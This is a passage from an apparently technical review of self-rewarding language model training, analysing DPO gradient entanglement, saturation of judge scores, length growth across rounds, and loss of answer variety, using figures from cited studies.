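where *k* is positive and depends on the step size, β and the weight. Each change contains the dot product of the two gradients, so the model cannot adjust one response independently of the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this *gradient entanglement*.

Suppose *g_w* has length 2 and *g_l* has length 3. The table shows what happens as they come to point the same way, with changes in units of *k*:

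| Cosine between the gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gain in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −9 | 13 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | −1.4 | −3.6 | 2.2 |

In every row, the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, as the loss requires. But once the cosine passes two-thirds, the chosen response becomes less likely in absolute terms. High similarity could make both responses more likely if *g_w* were the longer gradient, and the chosen response could not become less likely if the gradients were equally long. Similarity is therefore harmful only when the gradients differ in length. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the longer gradient, and that DPO lowered both probabilities when they trained 7B and 8B models on a summarization dataset.

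The gradients align mainly because the responses share tokens. In another simplified model, the two responses are identical except for one word in the middle. Training doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens before that word, and it makes the chosen word more likely. It makes the tokens after that word less likely if the language model assigned them a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one.

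Suppose a token that both responses share after the differing word has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one, with only one alternative in each. Training pushes the token's probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, and because the two contexts are nearly the same, each push affects both. The downward push is stronger because the token was less likely in the rejected response. The token's log-probability in the chosen response therefore falls by 0.04, in units where the differing word gains 1 if its two options were equally likely. Twenty-five such tokens cancel that gain, and with more of them the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely.

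Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more likely only when the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". When both responses had the same ending, the chosen response's probability fell, and it fell further when that ending was longer. The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were closely aligned.

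*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*, and likewise attributes it to similar pairs. Probabilities add up to one, so if both responses become less likely, others must become more likely. In the paper's experiments, these could be responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts could make it less safe. The paper introduces a score based on the similarity of the model's hidden embeddings to find the pairs responsible. Removing high-scoring pairs could prevent the damage.

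Displacement may matter less in a self-rewarding loop. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues were mainly concerned with cases where the chosen response is close to ideal, such as a human demonstration. They acknowledge that the goal is less clear when a model still in training writes both responses, as happens in this loop. The chosen response is then only the best of a few samples, so the model improves if it shifts probability from that response to a better one. Answers to open-ended prompts also tend to diverge early, unlike the near-copies in the sentiment test.

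In the table's last row, the useful gain and the harmful fall are both small, but an optimizer that restores the size of the step enlarges them.

### A theory in which alikeness counts as success

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, arguing that repeated rounds of self-rewarding stabilise a model and overcome a poor start. In the loop they analyse, a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model rather than a score from a prompted judge. The responses the model is already most likely to produce therefore get the highest rewards.

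With a perfect update, each round raises the probability of every response to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β at 0.1, the power is 11, and one round raises the first answer's probability to 99.6%, whether or not it is a good answer.

Fu and colleagues track this through the *policy condition number*:

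$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p^*(x)}\right]$$

Here *p\**(*x*) is the probability of the model's most likely response to prompt *x*. If this probability is 50% for every prompt, κ is 2. If the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, κ is 1, its lowest possible value. Fu and colleagues regard a high κ as a sign of a badly prepared model. They prove that in the worst case a single update based on *n* pairs is unreliable when κ is about as large as *n*.

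For repeated rounds, they state a bound on the share of prompts for which the final model gives its likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound after *T* rounds is

$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + a^{T-1}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad a = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{-1/2}$$

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number and γ measures the smallest lead of the likeliest response over the runner-up. The constant *c* is the lowest probability that the likeliest response has for any prompt in any round. Only the second term in the numerator depends on the starting model, and because *a* is below 1, it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues take this decay as the explanation of why self-rewarding works.

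The guarantee is weaker than it appears. The likeliest response never has a probability below *c*, even under the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/*c*. The second term therefore starts no larger than the first, and removing it would at most halve the bound. The formula for how many rounds it takes to overcome a poor start has the same flaw. Its numerator, log(*c*κ₀), is never positive, so any number of rounds is enough. The perfect update does lower κ, as the three-answer example shows, but the theorem adds little evidence that repetition overcomes a poor start.

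The definition of κ also has a consequence for training pairs. Two independent samples for one prompt are both the likeliest response with probability *p\**². Averaged over prompts, the chance that two samples coincide is therefore at least

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p^*(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}_x[p^*(x)]\big)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa^2}$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average, and the second holds because the average of 1/*p\** is at least 1 divided by the average of *p\**. At least 1% of sample pairs are identical when κ is 10, and at least 64% are when κ is 1.25. By the same reasoning, when κ is 1.25, all seven samples would be the same for at least 21% of prompts, and those prompts would produce no training pair.

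So the consistency that Fu and colleagues count as success also makes the samples alike. They note that experiments show fast early gains followed by a plateau, which fits their account of a model stabilizing. In their setting, the same pattern fits equally well with a model running out of distinct answers to compare.

The calculation applies best to short answers. If a model gives each token in its most likely response a probability of 0.9, a 200-token response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, and κ is above a billion. The minimum chance of an exact repeat is then practically zero, though the samples may still be very similar. A κ that large would also be far greater than the number of pairs in a round, which is a few thousand. Fu and colleagues warn, based on their analysis, that one update can fail in this situation.

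When the reward is log-probability, the most likely answer always scores highest, so every perfect update concentrates the model further on it. A prompted judge can instead prefer an answer the model rarely writes. Training on that preference would move probability away from the usual answer, at least until the preferred answer became the usual one.

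## Judges' scores crowding at the top of the scale

A prompted judge can steer a model away from its usual answers only while the judge's scores separate those answers. Two responses may get the same score because they are equally good, or because the better one can't score any higher. In the second case, called *score saturation*, scores crowd near the top of the scale and training pairs become unreliable even though the responses still differ.

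In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rank machine translations, either by scoring each one separately or by looking at all the candidates together. Average ranking accuracy was 56.17% with separate scores and 70.11% with joint ones. On the hardest test, which set an expert's translation against the best of four from a weaker model, accuracy rose from 51.26% to 88.89%. The judge and the translations were the same both times, so separate scoring had hidden differences that the judge could detect. Self-rewarding loops also score each response separately, though their judge is usually a much weaker model.

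High scores are common even before self-rewarding training starts. Yuan and colleagues found so many 4s in their seed judging examples that they discarded some to keep the scores from being too skewed. General-purpose judges also give high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that chosen responses often scored above 8 on a ten-point scale, and that even rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8 with two of the judges.

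### How judge training pushed the scores up

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has the best record of scores rising during a loop. Wu and colleagues had the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct write seven responses to each validation prompt, then had the judge from different rounds score each response eleven times. The mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. Better answers cannot explain the rise, because the responses stayed the same. A higher mean is harmless by itself, since adding the same amount to every score would leave the chosen and rejected pairs unchanged. But the scale stops at 5, and the gap between the mean and the maximum shrank from 0.9 points to less than 0.3.

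Scores probably crowd at the top of the scale because the meta-judge favours high ones. When two judgments of a response gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second.

Suppose the judge scores a response eleven times and its scores range from 3 to 5. A meta-judge that favours high scores will give the best rating to a judgment ending in 5 and the worst to one ending in 3. DPO on this pair makes the judge more likely to give such a response a 5 and less likely to give it a 3. If the response deserved a 3, an accurate meta-judge would have reversed the pair. The two judgments in a pair often had very different scores, since Wu and colleagues picked the responses whose scores varied most. The judge and the meta-judge are the same network, so training one changes the other. The jump from 63% to 98% came after one round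 of judge training.

The meta-judge's position bias also grew. By Wu and colleagues' measure, which they don't define precisely, it rose from 43.92% to 68.11% overall, and from 47.79% to 87.75% for judgments with the same score. For judgments with different scores, it was 56.18%. That figure can't cover the same comparisons as the 97.68% win rate for higher scores. If the higher score had won 97.68% of all comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders, the judgment shown first could have won at most 52.3% of them. The 97.68% therefore probably leaves out verdicts that flipped with the order. This hardly weakens the explanation, because a flipped verdict credits both judgments equally, so the ratings still mostly reflect the preference for high scores.

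Wu and colleagues list ties and saturation among the limitations of their work. They write that small differences in quality often produced ties, that scores approached the maximum as training went on, and that the judge's tendency to give higher scores sped this up. Better responses and a more lenient judge probably both raised scores during training. The test on fixed responses measures only the judge's effect.

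The judge also began giving scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric calls for whole numbers. Wu and colleagues thought this restored some of its ability to tell responses apart. A finer scale can do that. When *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) increased the number of possible scores from 9 to 99, ties fell sharply for most methods that report a single discrete score. Where those methods had not tied, they were already about as accurate as averaging over the judge's possible scores, so they had been giving equal scores to responses that the judge could tell apart.

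### Did the judge get worse at ranking?

Wu and colleagues compared their judges with GPT-4 on the seed model's responses, using two kinds of pairs. For *self-chosen pairs*, the judge scored seven responses to a prompt, and GPT-4 compared the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. For *GPT-4-chosen pairs*, the seed model wrote two responses, and Wu and colleagues kept the pair only if GPT-4 preferred the same response regardless of which was shown first.

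The table shows how often the judge agreed with GPT-4, excluding ties. Wu and colleagues do not report the number of ties, but we can calculate it because they give agreement both without ties and with each tie counted as half an agreement. Their figures for GPT-4-chosen pairs fit a total of 168, close to the 170 they state.

| Round | Self-chosen, plain loop | Self-chosen, meta-rewarding | GPT-4-chosen, plain loop | GPT-4-chosen, meta-rewarding | Ties in 168, plain loop | Ties in 168, meta-rewarding |
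|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 73.51% | 73.51% | 51.79% | 51.79% | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 59.59% | 68.75% | 57.97% | 57.23% | 30 | 16 |
| 2 | 60.00% | 72.34% | 53.43% | 56.58% | 37 | 39 |
| 3 | 72.68% | 76.80% | 55.90% | 61.24% | 7 | 39 |
| 4 | 78.42% | 79.33% | 53.12% | 59.54% | 8 | 37 |

The self-chosen pairs are evidence that the judge was not failing. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose by almost 19 points between the first and fourth rounds of the plain loop, and by more than 10 with meta-rewarding, even though scores had crowded toward the top of the scale. But part of that rise only recovered an earlier drop. Agreement was 73.51% before the first round, so the net gain was only about five or six points. The figures also exclude roughly half of the self-chosen pairs as ties. In these cases GPT-4 probably changed its verdict when the order of the responses changed, because the judge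 ties only when all seven responses have the same average score.

The GPT-4-chosen pairs show no clear trend. With about 160 pairs, sampling error is roughly 8 percentage points either way, so the plain loop's 53.12% in the fourth round can't be distinguished from chance. These pairs are harder to rank because, on a bell curve, two random responses lie about 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 2.7 for the best and worst of seven. The loop trains on the extremes, so the result on the self-chosen pairs matters more for training.

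In the meta-rewarding loop, ties rose from 16 to 39 in the second round and stayed there, which is consistent with saturation. Fractional scores evidently did not prevent saturation. In the plain loop, ties almost disappeared after the second round, but agreement with GPT-4 did not improve, so the judge was giving different scores to more responses without ranking them any better.

On human-written responses, by the same arithmetic, the meta-rewarding judge tied about 36% of pairs after the first round and 9% after the second. Its agreement with human rankings, excluding ties, rose from 61.98% to 68.33% and then fell to 64.82% by the fourth round. Wu and colleagues attribute the later decline to the growing difference between the model's own responses and human ones. Yuan and colleagues' much larger judge improved in both of its rounds.

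These tests all use fixed responses, but a judge inside the loop has to rank the newest model's answers, and it can do much worse there. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a self-judged DPO loop in which the judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while losing most of its ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

### What the number of pairs can reveal

Pair counts are another way to check for saturation, because the loop discards a prompt when all its responses get the same score. If saturation were producing more ties each round, the number of pairs should fall.

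It did not fall steadily when Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the plain loop as a baseline for their own method in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They ran three rounds on Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with four responses per prompt and the usual five-point rubric. The main text gives 4,000 prompts per round, but an appendix gives 5,000.

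| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: pairs kept | 3,696 | 3,588 | 3,646 |
| Prompts lost, out of 4,000 | 7.6% | 10.3% | 8.9% |
| Prompts lost, out of 5,000 | 26.1% | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct: pairs kept | 3,075 | 2,957 | 3,168 |
| Prompts lost, out of 4,000 | 23.1% | 26.1% | 20.8% |
| Prompts lost, out of 5,000 | 38.5% | 40.9% | 36.6% |

The smaller number is more likely, because the versions of the loop that Zhou, Guo and colleagues ran with continuous scores, which almost never tie, yielded 4,000 pairs in every round. With either number as the denominator, the share of lost prompts rose slightly in the second round and fell in the third, so there is no sign that ties became more common.

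A steady count of pairs is weak evidence that the judge still works, because a pair only requires one of the four scores to differ. A judge that ignored the responses and gave each a 5 with probability 0.7 and a 4 otherwise would give all four the same score with probability 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴, or about 25%. It would therefore still produce pairs for about 75% of prompts, which is within the range of 74% to 79% of 4,000 prompts that Mistral-7B-Instruct kept.

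Other results from Zhou, Guo and colleagues suggest that many of the pairs were poor. On RewardBench, where the better response is known, the judges' accuracy was only about 50% for Mistral-7B and 60% for the Instruct version, even with ties excluded. The researchers also compared the judge's preferences with those implied by the responses' DPO rewards. For Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 49.53%, 50.33% and 52.47% of new pairs over the three rounds, about the rate expected by chance.

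Calculating tie rates from the pair counts in Yuan and colleagues' two rounds would also require the number of prompts each round started with. The second round may have produced more pairs only because it used more prompts.

### When noise picks the pair

Near the top of the scale, small random differences between judgments can decide which responses form a pair. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, even the most consistent judges departed from their own usual rating about a quarter of the time. Averaging several judgments reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

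Suppose the judge gives only 4s and 5s, and that its long-run averages for seven responses range evenly from 4.60 to 4.90. A response with an average of 4.60 gets a 5 on 60% of readings, and one with an average of 4.90 gets a 5 on 90%. With eleven readings of each, as in Wu and colleagues' loop, one plausible outcome is:

| Response | Long-run average | 5s in eleven readings | Score in this round | Result |
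|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.60 | 7 | 4.64 | dropped |
| B | 4.65 | 9 | 4.82 | dropped |
| C | 4.70 | 6 | 4.55 | rejected response |
| D | 4.75 | 8 | 4.73 | dropped |
| E | 4.80 | 11 | 5.00 | chosen response |
| F | 4.85 | 9 | 4.82 | dropped |
| G | 4.90 | 9 | 4.82 | dropped |

The best response, G, and the worst, A, both go unused. The pair that is used, C and E, has a score gap of 0.45, but their long-run averages are only 0.10 apart. The scores rank these two correctly, but if E had received six 5s and C eleven, the gap would have been the same size and the loop would have trained the model to prefer the worse response.

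The long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the noise left after eleven readings has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so noise accounts for around 60% of the variance in the scores. With three readings, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.24 and accounts for about 85% of the variance.

### Equal scores in reinforcement learning

Many newer training methods use reinforcement learning without forming pairs, but they too depend on differences between scores. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an *advantage* that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

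$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here *r_i* is the score of response *i* and *G* is the number of responses in the group. If every score is the same, every numerator is zero, and in practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, whether the shared score is 1 or 5. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts like this zero-variance prompts.

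*RecurSE* (2026) applies this method to a model that judges itself. The model writes several judgments of a response, and a synchronised copy of the model scores each judgment from 0 to 4. If every judgment gets a 4, the model learns nothing from that group. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that writes its own grading criteria. The criteria stop providing a signal once every sampled response meets them.

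When scores are nearly tied, the formula magnifies small differences. Scores of 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.8 produce the same advantages as scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1, about 0.58 for each of the first three responses and −1.73 for the last. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so a difference of 0.1 that came from noise can influence training as much as a real difference of 4.

Accuracy on a fixed test does not guarantee that a judge's scores will vary usefully during training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined several judges late in training, using eight groups of four responses for each. One judge with 8 billion parameters had done well on a fixed set of responses, but its scores were nearly constant within every group. The scores of a judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied more, and in the controlled comparison,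 an outside evaluator rated the model trained with that judge best. Eight groups is a small sample, but the result is a reason to be cautious about Wu and colleagues' agreement figures, which also come from fixed responses.

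## Response length over rounds

When a judge can barely separate a model's answers by quality, other features may decide which one scores highest, and length is the best documented of these. Models usually write longer answers over rounds of self-rewarding training, and because automatic evaluators also favour length, some of the reported gains may come from length alone.

The table gives average answer lengths on the AlpacaEval prompts.

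| | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (M1, M2, M3) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | | |
| Wang and colleagues, plain loop | 1,324 | 1,567 | 1,789 | 1,865 | 1,882 |
| Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on top-scored answers | 1,324 | 1,385 | 1,406 | 1,451 | 1,487 |
| Wu and colleagues, plain loop with length rule | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |
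| Wu and colleagues, meta-rewarding with length rule | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives response lengths in characters, the usual unit for this benchmark. Yuan and colleagues don't state a unit, but they almost certainly used characters too, since 2,552 tokens would be about 1,900 words, far too long for an average chat answer.

In their experiment, answers more than doubled in length over two rounds. In Wang and colleagues' plain self-rewarding loop, answers grew by 42% over four rounds. Most of that growth came in the first two rounds, and the last round added only 17 characters.

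Wang and colleagues also trained the same model without rejected responses, by fine-tuning it on the answers it had scored highest. Its answers lengthened by only 12%. Training on the highest-scored answers seems to explain some of the lengthening, and the contrast with rejected responses more of it. But DPO also changed the model far more in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), where annotated answers always serve as the chosen responses, lengths went from 1,712 to 1,150, then 1,705 and 1,404. Each round may have overshot the length of the annotated answers and the next corrected it, but a self-rewarding loop has no such outside standard of length.

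### How a small lean builds up

Wu and colleagues attribute the increase in length to the judge, which tends to give long responses higher scores. The five-point rubric awards points for covering the question, and longer answers usually cover more, even though length is not itself a criterion.

Selection then amplifies this bias toward length. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with length, answers to the same prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 300 characters, and both scores and lengths follow bell curves. Of two random answers, the higher-scoring one will be about 68 characters longer on average (0.2 × 1.13 × 300). With seven answers, the average difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones is 162 characters (0.2 × 2.70 × 300). Choosing the best and worst of seven also widens the average gap in quality by the same factor.

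After DPO trains the model on these pairs, it starts the next round writing longer answers. The reference model changes too, so the loss doesn't pull answers back toward their original length.

A judge's preference for length could matter more as answers converge in quality. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of three independent parts: quality (standard deviation 0.5), a preference for length (0.1) and noise (0.3). The correlation between score and length is then 0.17, and chosen responses are on average 137 characters longer than rejected ones. If the spread of quality falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the correlation rises to 0.30 and the difference to 244 characters. The model would then learn less about quality and more about length from the pairs. But if the spread of lengths also halved, the difference would fall to about 63 characters. Recording the lengths of both responses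 in every round would show which of these happens.

### What DPO adds

DPO can also lengthen responses when no model acts as judge. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two fixed sets of human preferences, one for conversations and one for summaries. Preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in the conversations (79.6 against 75.7) and 8% longer in the summaries (37.9 against 35.2). Yet after ordinary DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, far outside the usual range of the training data. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from its reference, produced longer answers.

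One plausible reason is that the chosen response is longer in many pairs. The content of a good answer changes from prompt to prompt, but whenever the rejected response stops first, DPO makes stopping at that point less likely. These small updates can add up across thousands of unrelated prompts. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also attributes part of the effect to DPO, and presents a proof that its optimisation is sensitive to length. The paper's modified version of DPO performed better than standard DPO while producing outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

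Park and colleagues corrected for length by adding a term to the margin *m* in the DPO loss:

$$m' = m + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.38 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter, instead of the usual 0.5. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

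The correction kept answers much closer to their original length. Park and colleagues then compared models that wrote equally long answers, one trained with the correction and a low β, the other with ordinary DPO and a high β. As judged by GPT-4, the corrected model's win rate was nearly 20% higher on conversations and nearly 15% higher on summaries. Some of the change that β allows had therefore gone into making answers longer under ordinary DPO.

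### One round against several

Park and colleagues trained each model once, on responses it had not written. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the model write its own responses and repeated the training. They ranked the responses with PairRM, a separate model that stays frozen, so changes in the judge between rounds could not have caused any lengthening.

Shen and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct once on about 60,000 pairs. Its AlpacaEval answers averaged 1,623 characters when the responses in the pairs came from other models, and 2,198 when it had written them itself. They then kept the total number of pairs constant and divided it among different numbers of rounds. More rounds raised the best scores the model could reach, but also lengthened its answers more. Length was generally less of a problem with stronger starting models.

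The self-written pairs were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 between chosen and rejected responses, against 0.64 for pairs from other models. Similarity was measured by comparing vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model. Shen and colleagues suggest that similarity causes the lengthening, because training a model to separate two nearly identical responses produces an exaggerated gradient that pushes the model toward long, uninformative answers. Wang and colleagues argue instead that similar pairs make the gradient vanish.

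Shen and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and their comparison can't isolate the effect of similarity, because the self-written responses also started out longer. Dividing the average total log-probability of each kind of response by its average per-token log-probability gives a rough length of about 400 tokens for both chosen and rejected self-written responses, about 320 for chosen responses from other models, and about 240 for rejected ones. By this estimate, the chosen self-written responses were no longer than the rejected ones, so a large length bias in PairRM is an unlikely cause. A small bias remains possible, since the estimate could miss a difference of a few percent, and 5% was enough in Park and colleagues' conversations.

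Their remedy changes the margin to

$$m' = \beta\,\big(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *s* is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the model in training or its reference. At the start of a round the two are equal, so a pair's weight is σ(αβ*s*_ref) rather than 0.5. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities. Suppose a long chosen response has a log-probability of −120 and a short rejected one −100. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the pair's weight is 0.40, and if the labels were reversed it would be 0.60. The method thus tends to favour short chosen responses, though only loosely, because log-probability depends on more than length. A second term in the loss directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

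Training with this loss raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 46.2%, while its average answer length grew from 1,899 to 1,977 characters. Repeatedly training a model on its own responses can therefore greatly improve its win rate without making its answers much longer, at least with an outside ranker.

### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

Wu and colleagues left the DPO loss alone and changed how the loop selects pairs. Their rule treats responses with scores near the top as equally good and chooses the shortest of them. It treats those near the bottom as equally bad and rejects the longest. A parameter ρ sets the size of both groups:

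$$\text{chosen: shortest with score} \ge (1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

$$\text{rejected: longest with score} \le (1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\,S_{\max}$$

*S*_max and *S*_min are the highest and lowest scores for the prompt. With ρ at 0, the rule reduces to the ordinary one. If scores run from 3.9 to 4.9 and ρ is 0.4, the chosen response must score at least 0.6 × 4.9 + 0.4 × 3.9 = 4.5, and the rejected one at most 0.6 × 3.9 + 0.4 × 4.9 = 4.3. Seven invented responses show the effect:

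| Response | Score | Length in characters | Ordinary rule | With ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 2,400 | chosen | |
| B | 4.7 | 2,100 | | |
| C | 4.5 | 1,700 | | chosen |
| D | 4.4 | 1,900 | | |
| E | 4.3 | 2,200 | | rejected |
| F | 4.1 | 1,600 | | |
| G | 3.9 | 1,500 | rejected | |

Under the ordinary rule, the chosen response is 900 characters longer than the rejected one. Under the length rule, it is 500 characters shorter, but the score gap between them falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

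The rule therefore narrows the score gap by design. The smallest gap it allows is 1 − 2ρ times the range of scores, so with ρ at 0.4 a pair may keep only a fifth of the original gap. In the earlier example of a judge that gives only 4s and 5s, noise in the difference between two averaged scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a gap of 0.2 could easily have the wrong sign. Even so, the fourth round of meta-rewarding, which used a ρ of 0.4, raised the length-controlled win rate by four points.

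To test the rule, Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the plain loop's fourth-round model. All started from the same third-round model, whose answers averaged 1,967 characters.

| Fourth round of the plain loop | Length | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 2,063 | 36.11% | 34.68% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 31.95% | 35.83% |
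| Filter out responses over 2,500 | 1,982 | 33.33% | 32.90% |

As ρ rose, answers became 12% shorter and the plain win rate fell by about four points, while the length-controlled win rate rose by about one. The one-point rise is small for a test of 805 prompts, where the standard error of a simple win rate near 35% is about 1.7 points. It is safer to conclude that the shorter answers showed no detectable loss after correcting for length.

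Filtering out long responses lowered both win rates and hardly changed the average length. The effect on length may have been small because the judge could still favour the longer of the remaining responses.

The meta-rewarding loop needed a stronger length rule to stop its answers from growing. They grew from 2,064 characters to 2,212 with ρ at 0, 2,127 at 0.3 and 2,067 at 0.35, and shrank to 2,003 at 0.4. A value of 0.3 had shortened answers in the plain loop but still allowed growth here, perhaps because training the judge had strengthened its preference for length. The meta-judge had a similar preference, choosing judgments that were longer on average than those it rejected. Wu and colleagues report win rates only for ρ at 0.4, so the rule's effect on quality in this loop is unknown.

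These experiments varied only one round. Turning off the rule for that round made responses 5% longer in the plain loop and 7% longer in meta-rewarding, much less than the 42% and 64% increases in Yuan and colleagues' two rounds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote answers of about 1,900 characters, so its answers may have had less room to grow.

### Where answers did not lengthen

The models in Wang and colleagues' plain loop wrote longer answers only to some kinds of prompt. On Arena-Hard, their average answer length was 652 before training and 578, 592, 592 and 613 over the four rounds. These figures are probably in tokens, the unit Shen and colleagues use for that benchmark. If so, 652 is roughly 2,600 characters, about twice the length of the same model's AlpacaEval answers. The loop seems to have lengthened answers that started short and changed long ones little.

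With a different reward, answers can even shrink. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, studied test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model samples many solutions to a maths problem, treats the most common final answer as correct, and learns from the solutions that reach it. Their method adds a small bonus for solutions of unusual length, but only on problems where the model's answers mostly agree:

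$$R_{\text{div}} = 0.05 \times \min\!\left(\frac{|l - \mu|}{\sigma},\; 2\right)$$

In this formula, *l* is the solution's length, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of solutions in the batch that reached the accepted answer. A solution whose length is two standard deviations above or below the mean earns the full bonus of 0.1.

Without the bonus, the average length soon fell to about 1,000 tokens, and its standard deviation later dropped to between 600 and 800. With the bonus, the average rose to between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens and the standard deviation to between 1,200 and 1,400. Li and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to shortcuts, since a short, formulaic solution earns the reward as reliably as a careful one once the model answers a problem consistently.

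That experiment used majority votes on maths problems, so it is weak evidence of how a prompted judge would score a chat answer. It does show that repeatedly training a model on its own outputs does not inherently lengthen them, and that whether they grow or shrink depends on which outputs are rewarded.

### Are the longer answers better?

Length and quality can rise together because a fuller answer is often more useful. Yuan and colleagues noted that length might explain part of their models' advantage and said the question needed more study. Their blind comparisons favoured the later models, but people may also prefer longer answers. They also grouped the AlpacaEval prompts by the length of answer each called for, and win rates rose steadily in every group. This suggests that the gains were not limited to prompts that called for long answers, though the evaluator's preference for length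 could have raised all of these rates.

Length-controlled win rates give a better estimate. In Wang and colleagues' plain loop, the uncorrected win rate rose by 13.7 points and the length-controlled rate by 11.2, so about four-fifths of the gain remained after the correction. In Wu and colleagues' plain loop with the length rule, the length-controlled rate rose by ten points while answers grew by only 3%. Length therefore cannot explain most of the improvement in these two experiments. In Shen and colleagues' one-round comparison, however, switching to self-written responses raised the uncorrected rate by 8.8 points but the length-controlled rate by only 2.9.

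The correction may remove some real improvement along with the bias, because it does not separate longer answers that won by including more useful material from those that won because the evaluator scores long text higher. It also does not correct for any other features that both the judge and the evaluator score highly, such as a confident tone.

Tests with fixed answers avoid the problem because extra words don't raise the score. Wang and colleagues' 8B model improved only slightly on them over four rounds, from 53.0% to 55.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 22.0% to 23.8% on HumanEval, a programming test. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, but M3 scored lower on GSM8K (57.70% against 60.27%) and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge (31.86% against 35.48%). Yuan and colleagues had expected little change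 on such tests because their training prompts were mostly unrelated to these skills.

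## Variety among a model's answers over rounds

If repeated training makes a model's answers to a prompt more alike, its best and worst answers become more alike too. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason chosen and rejected responses converge, but they cite earlier work for the loss of variety and report no measurement of it in their own training loop.

Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the relevant variety is *within-prompt variety*, the differences among a model's answers to one prompt. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) calculated the next-token probabilities of a small Qwen model at 200 points in four books, with the sampling temperature set to 0.1. Two tokens drawn at the same point would match 90% of the time on average, compared with only about 2% for two tokens drawn at randomly chosen points. Seven samples from such a model for one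 prompt would mostly be copies, even though its text pooled across prompts would look varied.

A model's answers must vary to form a useful preference pair, but variety does not guarantee one. For example, a judge may have no good reason to prefer any of seven paraphrases of the same advice, even though they differ in wording.

### Measuring variety

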